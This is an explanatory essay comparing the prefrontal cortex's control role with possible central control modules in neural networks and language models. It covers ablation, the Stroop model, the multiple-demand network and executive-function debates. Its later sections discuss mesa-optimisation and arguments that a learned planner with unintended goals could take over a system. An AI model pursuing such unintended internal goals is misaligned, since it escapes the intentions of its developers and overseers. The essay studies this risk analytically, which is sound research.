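# Whether neural networks develop a central control module like the prefrontal cortex, and whether large language models can avoid one

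## What would count as a central control module

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, but does not specify how the network should organise its work. A network that learns to translate, add and answer questions might do all of it with thousands of small rules, each changing the output slightly and none controlling the others. Or it might form a central control module, a part that holds the current goal ("translate this") and directs the rest. Many neuroscientists think the human brain has something like this in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

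AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A central control module would matter to them because it might contain a model's goals, including goals that nobody meant to train into it. (A trained network that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own is called a mesa-optimiser.) The module could therefore be dangerous, but it would also be an obvious place to inspect.

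### Networks, training and ablation

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. What a network has learned sits in its weights, and the usual method for setting them is gradient descent. For each weight w, the method works out how the error L would change if w changed slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

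w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The formula has no term for tidiness, separate parts or a controller. If any of these appears, it helped lower the error, something in the tasks or the design favoured it, or it arose by accident.

A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so that its state at each moment depends on the new input and on its previous state. It can therefore hold an instruction after the instruction has gone from the input. Large language models use a different design, the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These lists pass up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, give the arithmetic of one layer, which comes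 to this if one leaves out a rescaling step:

h₁ = h₀ + A(h₀) + F(h₀ + A(h₀))

The running list h is the residual stream. A is the contribution of the attention heads, which mostly carry information from one token's stream to another's. F is the contribution of the feed-forward neurons, which work on each token separately and often supply stored facts.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can also train a network from scratch, for instance to play a game.

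Researchers can learn what a part of a trained network does by switching it off and seeing which abilities suffer. This is called ablation, and it is the counterpart of a brain lesion. They may set the part's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, which disturbs the rest of the network less. A fair test compares this with removing the same number of random units, since removing any units may do some harm. When researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, removed the language-specific units from language models, about 1% of the total, the models could no longer write coherent text. Removing random units did not have that effect.

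### Four ways to organise the work

Simple arithmetic is a well-documented example of distributed processing. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models to see how they complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found no procedure like the column subtraction that children learn. In Llama3-8B, one neuron becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns. Each adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up highest. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for correct answers.

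This is strong evidence about how the models get from a sum to its answer, but much weaker evidence about whether anything directs them to do sums. Nikankin and colleagues tested their circuit by setting each component outside it to that component's average over arithmetic prompts, and the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. But a signal meaning "this is arithmetic" would be much the same in all those prompts, so averaging would preserve it even if it came from outside the circuit.

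Distributed processing can also produce orderly, purposeful behaviour. A school of fish turns together because each fish keeps its distance from its neighbours and follows the average direction of the group. *A new era for executive function research* (Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett, 2021) uses this example to argue against the idea of a central executive in the brain. *Control without controllers* (Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden, 2016) had earlier drawn the same parallel with social animals, suggesting that many small agents may carry out both control and the processes under control. So a network's competent pursuit of a goal is not, by itself, evidence that one part of it controls the rest.

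A network can have specialised modules without a central controller. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines modules as subsystems with strong internal connections and weak external ones, which typically each do one job largely on their own. For example, a network that labels pictures of coloured shapes might have one module for colour and one for shape. Both run on every picture, and a fixed last step combines their outputs into a label such as "white cube". Neither module controls the other. Many modular designs add a router, a separate function that picks which modules run. A router somewhat resembles a controller, but it may sort inputs token by token according to their surface features and keep no record of any goal.

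In a shared workspace, many processes read from and write to one small store. If one process recognises a person's name and writes it there, the processes for memory, grammar and spelling can all use it, and nothing in the store picks which of them acts. The residual stream partly fits this description. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes it as the single medium through which every attention head and every neuron communicates, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream does no processing itself. Designers build this medium into every transformer, so its presence is not evidence for or against a controller. It is also not especially small, with tens of thousands of dimensions in large models. A narrower store inside the stream would be a workspace in the stricter sense, and researchers have reported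 one in Anthropic's Claude models.

A central controller acts on other processes. Zhou, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, cite a century-old comparison of such control to a railway switch, which reroutes traffic. In a neural network, a small group of units might keep the instruction "translate" active while the network processes a sentence full of numbers, strengthening the units that translate and weakening those that add.

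Modularity and centralisation are therefore separate properties. Modularity is how far a network divides into parts with their own jobs, while centralisation is whether one part directs the others. The colour-and-shape network is modular but has no centre. A network in which a small group of units steered one large undivided mass would be highly centralised but barely modular. *A Tri-network Model of Human Semantic Processing* explains that, in the study of brain networks, modules are communities of nodes with dense internal links, while hubs are nodes with a central role in the network. Hubs are easy to confuse with controllers, but a hub may only relay what reaches it, as a telephone exchange does.

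### Four criteria

Neuroscientists have no agreed test for a central control module. They still dispute whether the brain has one executive controller, many or none, as Badre points out in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*. The four criteria below are a working test for the cases that follow and do not come from any single paper.

1. Location: researchers can point to the part.
2. Breadth: the part serves many unlike tasks.
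3. Selection: the part selects among other processes according to the current goal.
4. Selective damage: removing the part harms goal-directed behaviour and spares routine behaviour.

Finding a control module takes more than mapping a network's connections. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) cautions that clusters in a network's connections or activity may not match any division of its functions. In the experiments of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), modules specialised in function only when their wiring was extremely separate. A control module could also be a pattern of activity across many neurons rather than a particular set of neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Barez and colleagues describe how researchers have turned to such patterns, which they treat as directions in the residual stream. One such direction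 can push a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Similarly, a direction that seems to carry a goal may not be the only place where the model represents that goal.

To count as broad, a module must contribute to tasks that are unlike each other. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation. The rest were shared between operations, but a neuron that helps with both addition and subtraction is still an arithmetic neuron. A better test would look for overlap between translation, arithmetic and spelling.

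Selection is the hardest criterion to establish. One approach is activation patching, which records a part's activity during one run of the network and copies it into another. Nikankin and colleagues used this method to find their circuit. To test a suspected controller, researchers could record its activity while the network follows an instruction to translate a sentence, then copy that activity into a run where the instruction was to add up the figures. If the network now translates, the activity is enough to switch the task. However, a part that only relays the instruction would also pass this test. Better evidence would be a part that shows the same activity for "translate this", for "in French, please" and for a goal that only the earlier conversation implies, and that also changes which other units affect the output.

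Zink and colleagues raise the old philosophical objection that a central executive only pushes the question back, because something must then control the controller. This regress need not arise in a trained network, where the controller would consist of weights set by gradient descent, like any other part, and its input would be the text. But calling a part "the controller" still doesn't explain how it selects.

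The last criterion, selective damage, is based on cognitive control, which means steering behaviour by a goal or rule against a stronger habitual response. Zhou and colleagues note that thoroughly learned habits can be carried out without it. Language models have similar habits, such as completing "Barack" with "Obama". Elhage and colleagues show that the most direct path through a transformer, which bypasses every layer, can capture such word pairs. A model could be told to follow "Barack" with any word except "Obama". A part of the model would meet the criterion if removing it made the model write "Obama" anyway but left its ordinary completions intact. The EPFL units do not meet it, because removing them destroyed fluent text and everything that depends on it.

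*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats modularity as a pronounced form of functional specialisation that comes in degrees, and central control may also come in degrees. If part of a network meets two of the four criteria, knowing which two is more useful than deciding whether to call it a controller.

### What ablation would show in an invented network

A hypothetical network receives short sentences containing numbers. A cue tells it to translate the sentence, add up its numbers or spell it backwards. Without a cue, it completes stock phrases, which is its routine behaviour. Before any ablation, it scores 95% on all four tasks. The table shows made-up percentages of correct answers after an ablation.

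| Arrangement | Part removed | Translate | Add | Spell backwards | Stock phrases | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed processing | Any 5% of units | 90 | 89 | 91 | 93 | Small slips everywhere |
| Specialised modules | The adding module | 95 | 4 | 94 | 95 | Wrong sums |
| Shared workspace | The store | 15 | 10 | 12 | 92 | Right task, garbled answer |
| Central controller | The controller | 32 | 31 | 32 | 95 | Good answer to the wrong task |

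The reasoning is the same as in lesion studies of the brain. *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* starts from the expectation that damage to a hub should disturb many kinds of thinking, and damage to a specialised region only a few. That is enough to tell the adding module from the rest. It is not enough to tell a workspace from a controller, since losing either one harms all three tasks and leaves the stock phrases nearly untouched. The errors have to separate them. Without its store, the network attempts the right task but its parts cannot pass each other their intermediate results. Without its controller, every skill is intact and the network picks among them blindly, so it is right about a third of the time. (If the store also held the cue, the two patterns would blur, and a real network may well combine them.)

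Blind picking is the simplest outcome, but perhaps not the most likely. If translation were the strongest habit, the network without its controller would translate whatever it received. It would score 95 on translation and 0 on both adding and spelling, the same as if it had lost two modules. A further ablation that also switched off the translating and spelling parts could distinguish the two cases. If the network could then add, the skill had been intact and stronger habits had been overriding it.

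Real ablations are harder to interpret than this. Barez and colleagues list the hydra effect, in which other components make up for a missing one, among the obstacles to controlling a model through its parts. Removing a controller that has a backup could therefore produce the mild, even losses expected of distributed processing. So could an ablation that missed a small controller. This makes it much harder to show that a network has no controller than to show that it has one.

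## The prefrontal cortex and the multiple-demand network

The prefrontal cortex makes up over 30% of the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It exchanges signals with almost all the sensory systems and with the systems for movement, memory and emotion, so it is well placed to direct them. In *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) proposed how it could do this.

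According to Miller and Cohen, pathways in the brain that lead from inputs to responses compete, and the one with the most support determines what a person does. Practice strengthens a pathway, so habits usually win. They propose that the prefrontal cortex holds a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the means of reaching it. This pattern sends extra excitation to the pathways that serve the goal, which can be enough for a weak pathway to beat a strong one.

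Their example is a pedestrian visiting England. In most of the world, the correct habit is to look left before stepping off the kerb, and people do it without thinking. In England, the visitor has to look right. As long as the knowledge "I am in England" stays active in the prefrontal cortex, it favours the pathway for looking right. If that activity fades, the old habit returns. After enough crossings, the new pathway is strong enough to work without prefrontal support.

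On this account, the prefrontal cortex only changes how easily the signals that turn the visitor's head pass along one route or another. Unlike a relay hub, it does not carry those signals itself. If this is right, people with prefrontal damage should keep their separate skills but have trouble using the right one at the right time.

### The Stroop task in numbers

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink, such as GREEN in red, and must name the ink colour. Adults have had much more practice at reading words than at naming colours, so they are slow and make mistakes when the two conflict. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, modelled this with a small neural network. One path leads from the printed word to the spoken response and another from the ink colour, each through its own intermediate units. The word path has stronger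 connections, which according to LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing The Stroop Model* resulted only from the amount of training on each task. Two control units represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word", and each sends extra input to the intermediate units on its own path.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Each intermediate unit follows the rule

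activity = max(0, s + g − 2)

Here s is the signal from the stimulus, which is 4 for a printed word, 3 for an ink colour, and 0 if the unit's word or colour is absent. The goal input g is 2 for every unit on the path the instruction favours, and 0 otherwise. The network gives the response with more support.

| Stimulus | Instruction | Support for "red" | Support for "green" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
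| GREEN in red ink | Name the colour | 3 | 2 | "red" |
| GREEN in red ink | None | 1 | 2 | "green" |
| GREEN in red ink | Read the word | 1 | 4 | "green" |
| Red patch, no word | None | 1 | 0 | "red" |
| GREEN in black ink | None | 0 | 2 | "green" |

Removing the goal input changes the result in the first row to the one in the second, so the network reads the word when it should name the ink. It can still name colours, as the red patch shows, but the word path overrides the colour path whenever the two conflict. Weakening the goal input below 1 has a similar effect, because the word's signal is still stronger. The goal input doesn't specify which colour to name, since it reaches the units for red ink and green ink equally and activates neither without a stimulus (0 + 2 − 2 = 0).

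If practice raised the colour signal from 3 to 5, the colour path would win 3 to 2 without any instruction. Cohen and colleagues concluded that behaviour can be more or less automatic, and experiments on people support this. *Learning and Automaticity* describes MacLeod and Dunbar's finding that naming colours looks controlled compared with reading words but automatic compared with naming shapes. So whether a behaviour counts as routine, and should therefore survive the removal of a controller, depends on what it competes with.

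Patients with frontal damage resemble the network without its goal input. They have difficulty with the Stroop task, especially when the instructions change often. Miller and Cohen also mention a patient who could do each step of making coffee but got the order wrong, stirring it before adding the cream.

The Wisconsin card sorting task shows a different problem. People sort cards by the colour, shape or number of the symbols on them, and the rule changes from time to time. Patients with frontal damage learn the first rule without much difficulty but cannot adapt when it changes. They seem to have trouble replacing one goal with another. A missing goal input doesn't explain this, because the first rule was also new to them when they learned it. A working controller must therefore maintain a goal despite distraction and also drop it at the right moment, and frontal damage can impair either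 ability.

### Evidence that the prefrontal cortex sends a bias

Experiments on monkeys give more direct evidence that prefrontal signals affect other regions. In one that Miller and Cohen describe, Tomita and colleagues (1999) trained monkeys to recall one object when shown another as a cue. The researchers cut the fibres between the left and right halves of the inferior temporal cortex, which stores visual memories, so that each half received images from only one side of the visual field. They left the connection between the two prefrontal cortices intact. When the cue appeared on the side from which one half received no images, neurons in that half still responded according to the object the monkey was recalling, but after a long delay. Cutting the prefrontal connection eliminated this response and disrupted the monkeys' performance.

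A relay could also produce this result. Asaad and colleagues (2000) provide better evidence for selection. They trained monkeys to alternate between three rules that used the same pictures and eye movements. Over half the neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe, changed their activity with the rule. Neurons that only relayed what the monkey saw or how it was about to move its eyes would not have done so.

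Prefrontal activity also lasts. When a monkey had to remember an object while other objects appeared, its prefrontal neurons kept up their activity for the remembered object, whereas neurons in its inferior temporal cortex soon responded to whichever object came last.

### The multiple-demand network

A central control module must also serve many different tasks. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, used the name "multiple-demand system" for a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active during many kinds of difficult tasks. (The parietal cortex lies towards the top and back of the head.) *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* notes that other researchers call roughly the same regions the cognitive control network or the task-positive network.

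Much of the early evidence came from brain scans averaged over many people. Because brains differ in layout, averaging can blur two neighbouring regions that do different jobs into one that seems to do both. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, avoided this by locating the regions separately in each person. Forty people read sentences and strings of made-up words in a scanner, and after each one decided whether a particular word had appeared in it. The task was harder with made-up words (80.3% correct) than with sentences (84.5%). Within 18 anatomical areas, the researchers picked out the spots in each brain that were more active for the made-up words.

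They then measured the same spots during six other tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. These included adding numbers, remembering positions in a grid, remembering digits and the Stroop task, and 13 to 16 of the participants did each one. Most of the 18 regions were more active in the hard version of at least six of the seven tasks. The pattern was weaker in the left anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and in the regions furthest forward in the prefrontal cortex. Areas at the tip of the temporal lobe did not show it, so difficulty does not raise activity everywhere in the brain.

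Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, drew a finer map from the scans of 449 people. They divided each person's cortex into 180 areas per hemisphere and made three comparisons:

- spotting a picture that matched the one shown two steps earlier, against spotting a fixed target picture
- hard against easy reasoning about shapes and textures
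- spoken arithmetic against listening to a story

Twenty-seven areas in each hemisphere were more active for the demanding task in all three comparisons. Ten of these formed a core with the strongest activity, and at rest their activity rose and fell together more closely than that of the other 17. When the researchers repeated the analysis on two separate groups of 210 people, they found 24 of the 27 areas again in one group and 25 in the other.

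Despite their shared activity, the multiple-demand areas showed small but very consistent differences, with some relatively more active for arithmetic and others for memory. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* reports that these areas also encode a rule differently depending on whether people hear it or see it.

A general effort signal would not explain all the activity in these regions. Fedorenko and colleagues point to other scanning studies in which the fine pattern of activity within them differed according to the task, the stimulus and the response. However, scans cannot show whether these regions direct other parts of the brain.

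### The language network as a contrast

The comparison between sentences and made-up words also identifies the language network, whose regions are more active for sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these regions respond weakly or not at all to the demanding tasks that activate the multiple-demand network. Regions of the two networks often lie next to each other, including within Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech.

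The human brain has both specialised modules, such as the language network, and a domain-general network, the multiple-demand network. The two may work together when a specialised module is not enough for a task. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes the multiple-demand network as barely active in well-learned tasks, and suggests that language tasks may engage it when a stroke has damaged the language network.

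### Damage and fluid intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as distinct from knowledge a person already has. Assem and colleagues cite lesion studies that link damage in particular frontal and parietal regions to disorganised behaviour and significant losses of fluid intelligence. This suggests that some of these regions are necessary for solving unfamiliar problems, as well as being active while people solve them.

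A stroke or tumour does not follow the borders of the ten core areas, and it may also cut fibres that connect other regions, so it is hard to tell which loss caused the deficit. A low score on unfamiliar problems also doesn't show that routine behaviour has survived, but Miller and Cohen cite work in which prefrontal damage impaired new learning but spared well-practised tasks.

### Does the brain have a central executive?

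In 1993 the psychologist Alan Allport argued that no single region could be a general-purpose executive. Directing attention alone involved the parietal cortex, the frontal eye fields, the superior colliculus in the midbrain and part of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The Expected Value of Control*, note that studies have also implicated the dorsal anterior cingulate in functions ranging from processing rewards to selecting actions. Outside the cortex, Assem and colleagues found multiple-demand activity mainly in the cerebellum and the caudate, part of the basal ganglia, which help to select and automate actions.

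The philosopher Denis Buehler defends the idea of an executive in *The Central Executive System*. He agrees that control involves many regions but argues that we should expect this if the prefrontal cortex acts on the others. In monkeys, for example, cooling the prefrontal cortex reduces activity in the inferior temporal cortex and makes recall worse. His argument works well for regions that only receive instructions, but less well for the cingulate and the basal ganglia, which may help to choose the instructions.

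Buehler also argues that psychologists can establish from behaviour alone that an executive system exists, without locating it in the brain. Such evidence may be enough for psychology, but it would not show an AI researcher which part of a network to inspect or remove.

An old objection to the idea of a central executive is that the executive itself would need explaining. This is often called the homunculus problem, after the imagined little person inside the head. Allport complained that the concept of an executive had "practically unconstrained explanatory powers". The philosopher Daniel Dennett insisted that theorists must break the executive down into parts simple enough to work without supervision.

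The Stroop network does this for one small task. Its control unit adds a number to the input of other units and cannot read or recognise colours. However, the experimenter switches the unit on. In the brain something else must activate the right goal, and Miller and Cohen propose that the brain learns to do this from reward. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine respond to a prediction error:

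prediction error = reward received − reward expected

When an action turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections between the situation and the prefrontal pattern that led to the success. The same signal may control gating by letting new information into the prefrontal cortex. After enough repetitions, the situation activates a suitable goal, so no inner person has to choose it. Miller and Cohen left open whether this learning could also explain how people change a subgoal, such as the next chess move, while keeping their overall strategy.

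Buehler replies to the homunculus objection that the executive does less than its critics suppose. When someone adds 123,145 and 224,187, the executive keeps the numbers and the carried digit in memory, suppresses distractions and switches back to the sum after an interruption, but it does not do the addition itself. In a study by Miyake and colleagues (2000), people did three tasks for each of these functions (switching, maintenance and inhibition), and a statistical analysis of their scores confirmed that the three are distinguishable. Friedman and Miyake later divided inhibition further, finding that the ability to ignore information that used to be relevant was unrelated to the ability to suppress a habitual response, contrary to an earlier claim that one ability was behind both.

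These results answer Allport's complaint that the concept can explain any result without predicting one. They give less support to the idea that the executive is "central". If people can be good at one executive function and poor at another, the functions may depend on partly separate mechanisms, and "the executive" may refer to several controllers.

Dennett thinks that nothing in the brain is in charge. Specialised processes compete and have access to each other's results, and control emerges from this. Global workspace theory, which describes a shared store of information, is closely related. Miller and Cohen agree with part of Dennett's view. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex strengthens the right response, which then competes locally with the wrong one, rather than suppressing the wrong one directly.

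The remaining disagreement is about whether the competition needs a lasting bias from outside. In the Stroop network it does, because the word path otherwise wins every time. But the model doesn't show that the bias must come from a single source, since several weak sources adding up to 2 would work as well as one. The monkey experiments indicate that the prefrontal cortex is an important source, but not that it is the only one.

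### Why brains might centralise control

No one can rerun evolution with one pressure removed, so biological explanations for this arrangement are partly guesswork. One possible explanation is that it saves energy. Active neurons use a lot of energy, and a brain could use less by redirecting existing pathways instead of building and maintaining a separate one for every task. Miller and Cohen make a similar point when they compare the brain to a railway, where switching between tracks is faster and perhaps cheaper than laying new ones. A language model has no such pressure in its training because the usual training error does not include energy use, although its developers pay for the electricity.

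Wiring could matter too, because nerve fibres take up space, and long ones take up more. Connecting each of 180 areas directly to every other would take 180 × 179 / 2 = 16,110 links, whereas connecting them all to one central area would take 179. This favours a hub, but a hub need not be a controller. Short local connections would also save wire, and would favour modules over a centre. Wiring length doesn't constrain a transformer in this way, since all its layers share the residual stream.

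The prefrontal cortex is among the last parts of the brain to mature. A controller that learns late can build on perceptual and motor skills that are already fairly stable. Pretraining a large language model has no such delay, because it adjusts all the weights from the start. Post-training is a loose parallel, since it comes after the model has acquired most of its skills.

The brain can learn from reward which goals suit which situations. A language model learns from reward only during reinforcement learning in post-training, so this learning starts later than in the brain and makes up a smaller part of training.

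The brain has to keep a goal active in memory because the instruction is soon gone. A transformer can attend to the instruction every time it produces a token, as long as the text is still in its context window, so it has less need for anything like sustained prefrontal activity.

Interference is the pressure that brains and language models most clearly share. Miller and Cohen argue that a larger repertoire of behaviour creates more opportunities for confusion, and van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, likewise propose that control keeps similar memories from being active together. A language model has learned a huge number of tasks with one set of weights, and can write only one token at a time. Something must stop it from adding up the numbers in a sentence it should translate. This may not require a controller, because the words of the instruction might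 favour the right processes directly.

### How the brain scores on the four criteria

The multiple-demand network partly meets the location criterion. Researchers can find its regions in individual people, but its core consists of ten areas per hemisphere scattered over the frontal, insular and parietal cortex. (The insula lies in a deep fold at the side of the brain.) The core areas are strongly connected to one another, and the boundary between them and the supporting regions is uncertain.

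**Breadth: met.** The same regions respond to arithmetic, spatial memory, reasoning and the suppression of habits, even when researchers analyse each brain separately.

The lateral prefrontal cortex largely meets the selection criterion. Its neurons change their activity with the rule, and interfering with prefrontal signals changes what happens elsewhere in the brain. The evidence for the rest of the multiple-demand network is mostly correlational.

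The **selective damage** criterion is largely met. Patients with frontal lobe damage lose flexibility and coordination while keeping many component skills, but natural lesions are too imprecise to isolate the multiple-demand network.

The best evidence for breadth comes from scans of a network in humans, while the best evidence for selection comes from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, so the scores do not all describe the same tissue. Assem and colleagues say researchers have not yet agreed on how the human network corresponds to regions in other primates.

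## The argument that capable agents need a central planner

The prefrontal cortex seems to hold goals and bias other parts of the brain towards them, but evolution may have produced this arrangement for reasons that do not apply to artificial networks. Some AI alignment researchers make a more general argument. They think that any system capable enough to cope with unfamiliar situations will contain a planner, and that the planner will end up in charge. If they are right, developers could not keep a central planner out of a language model without making the model less capable. The argument has five steps:

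1. Fixed rules work only in situations similar to those that shaped them.
2. The world keeps producing unfamiliar situations, so a very capable system must be able to make new rules for itself.
3. Making good rules requires a standard of success, because otherwise nothing separates a good rule from a bad one.
4. A general planner with such a standard does better than a collection of fixed rules, so training will favour it.
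5. Once a planner exists, it gradually takes over decisions from the fixed rules until it directs the whole system.

Only the last of the argument's five steps implies a central control module, since the other four could all be true of a network whose planning is spread through all its weights.

### Mesa-optimisation

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that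 network is called a mesa-optimiser.

The argument's main analogy is evolution. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that evolution selected, while humans can search for their own plans, so they can do things evolution never selected for, such as building computers. Humans also have their own goals, and may decide not to have children.

Some people in online discussions of alignment suggest that the prefrontal cortex may be a mesa-optimiser that formed inside a larger network as the brain learned from reward. The evidence about control does not go that far, because a module can exert control without the search through alternative plans that defines a mesa-optimiser. The bias that Miller and Cohen describe does not require such a search, and the control unit in the Stroop network never compares two options.

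A mesa-optimiser doesn't need a control module either. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a network that carries out a search, wherever in the network that happens, and warn that it does not mean a subsystem or "subagent" inside the network.

### When training would favour a planner

A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules, so it doesn't need a planner. Chess has far too many positions for this to work, and strong chess programs search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as tasks become more diverse, and they use a toy model to explain why.

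Suppose a network faces N situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training has a total optimisation power P, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of behaviours still under consideration. Training can spend part of this, f(x), on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whichever situation the network meets. The rest goes into tuning fixed rules, and has to be divided among all N situations:

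total per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

With the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², the best x is N/20, up to a maximum of 10, where f(x) equals P and nothing remains for tuning.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total | Total with fixed rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search hardly helps with 20 situations, but doubles the total with 200. This result depends heavily on the assumption that no two situations have anything in common. If a rule for one situation also worked in fifty others, training could divide its effort among fewer rules. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. The model also counts search wherever it occurs, so ten small planners could contribute as much as one large one.

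They list other conditions that might make mesa-optimisation more or less likely. The right-hand column below extends their analysis to large language models.

| Condition | Expected effect | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse tasks | More likely | Training covers a huge range of text and tasks |
| A need to model people, who themselves plan | More likely | People wrote much of the training text |
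| Large capacity | More likely | Models have billions of weights or more |
| Pressure towards compact solutions | More likely | The weights cannot store an answer to every prompt |
| Memory for intermediate results | More likely | Models can write out their reasoning and reread it |
| A limit on running time | Less likely | Each token passes through a fixed number of layers |
| Search that designers build in | Less likely | Usually absent from the model itself |

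Most of these conditions favour planning in language models, but gradient descent might still fail to produce it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed planner may be no more useful than having no planner. In that case, training can't produce even a planner that would work very well, because every series of small changes leading to it includes networks that perform worse.

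### How a planner might take over

The strong form of the argument comes from *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, in which Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, imagines a network learning to play platform games. The network begins with reflexes, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. When the height of its jump varies between levels, it learns to test the jump first and adjust its reflexes by a fixed formula, which does not yet require a goal.

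The game then adds levels where jumping also fires a weapon, and levels with vases that the player must not break. With enough combinations like these, the network cannot learn a separate adjustment for each one during training. It has to work out a good adjustment during play, so it must represent what counts as doing well.

Experimenting in the game is risky, so it helps the network to have an internal model of the level where it can test actions. Once it can test whole sequences of actions in that model, it can plan. At first, its reflexes usually override its plans. But planning leads the network into unfamiliar places where reflexes fail and planning still works, so training gives planning more and more influence. Ruthenis calls this highly speculative and expects the details to be wrong.

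Ruthenis argues in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* that the real world demands such flexibility because it has many levels of description. Modeling a complicated world in terms of high-level objects is efficient, but these objects often behave very differently from their parts. Knowing how particles interact does not tell anyone how to deal with an animal or a government. New levels keep appearing, and each needs its own rules.

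Ruthenis takes this further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that general intelligence is either present or absent, like Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. This intelligence would reside in a component that takes an objective as input and works out how to achieve it. The objective need not be fixed, but the component always needs one.

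The comparison with Turing-completeness gives more support to the idea that general intelligence is all-or-nothing than to the idea that it requires a particular component. Turing-completeness is a property of a whole system, and no single part has to provide it. The same might be true of general intelligence.

### What Nayebi's theorems prove

These arguments are informal. The nearest thing to a mathematical version is a set of theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) about what an agent must represent to perform well.

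In the main setting, the agent sees only part of its environment. Its history consists of everything it has observed and done so far. A test specifies a series of actions and asks whether some event will follow, and the agent bets yes or no. Its regret is

δ = 1 − V / V*

where V is its chance of winning the bet and V* is the best possible chance. If the event is 90% likely, an agent that always bets yes wins 90% of the time and has no regret. An agent that bets no a quarter of the time wins 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 0.22.

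Nayebi assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent's bets depend on its history only through an internal memory. The agent may act at random and make mistakes, as long as its average regret is low. The tests must include enough clear cases where yes is the right bet and enough where no is, because otherwise an agent that always bet yes could do well without representing anything.

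The memory theorem concerns histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. Suppose that two conversations both end with "Ann bought 12 apples and 7 pears." One began with a request to add up the numbers, and the other with a request to translate into French. The agent bets on whether the user will accept "19" as a reply, which is 90% likely in the first conversation and 10% likely in the second. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has the same chance of betting yes in each. It then wins half its bets on average, with a regret of about 0.44. An agent that does better must be in different memory states after the two conversations.

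A corollary extends this to mixtures of tasks. An agent that switches between kinds of task must track which kind it is doing whenever that affects the right bet. This supports the idea that a capable system represents something like its current task.

Another corollary establishes what Nayebi calls "informational modularity". If the tests fall into separate groups, an agent with low average regret must preserve the distinctions that matter to each group, although the guarantee is weaker for rare groups. This result does not require separate modules. The memory can be any function of the history, so the agent could mix the information for every group in one list of numbers. A complete transcript would also be an adequate memory, and a transformer has one in its context window. It can therefore meet the requirement without a part that stores the current task, although it must still use the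 instruction when it answers.

The theorems also don't specify where an agent stores this information. Nayebi proves that if two agents have very low regret on the same tests, and neither memory contains superfluous distinctions, then their memories are equivalent up to a reversible recoding. Such a recoding could turn a signal in one unit into a pattern across thousands of units, so a compact controller and a distributed one would count as equivalent.

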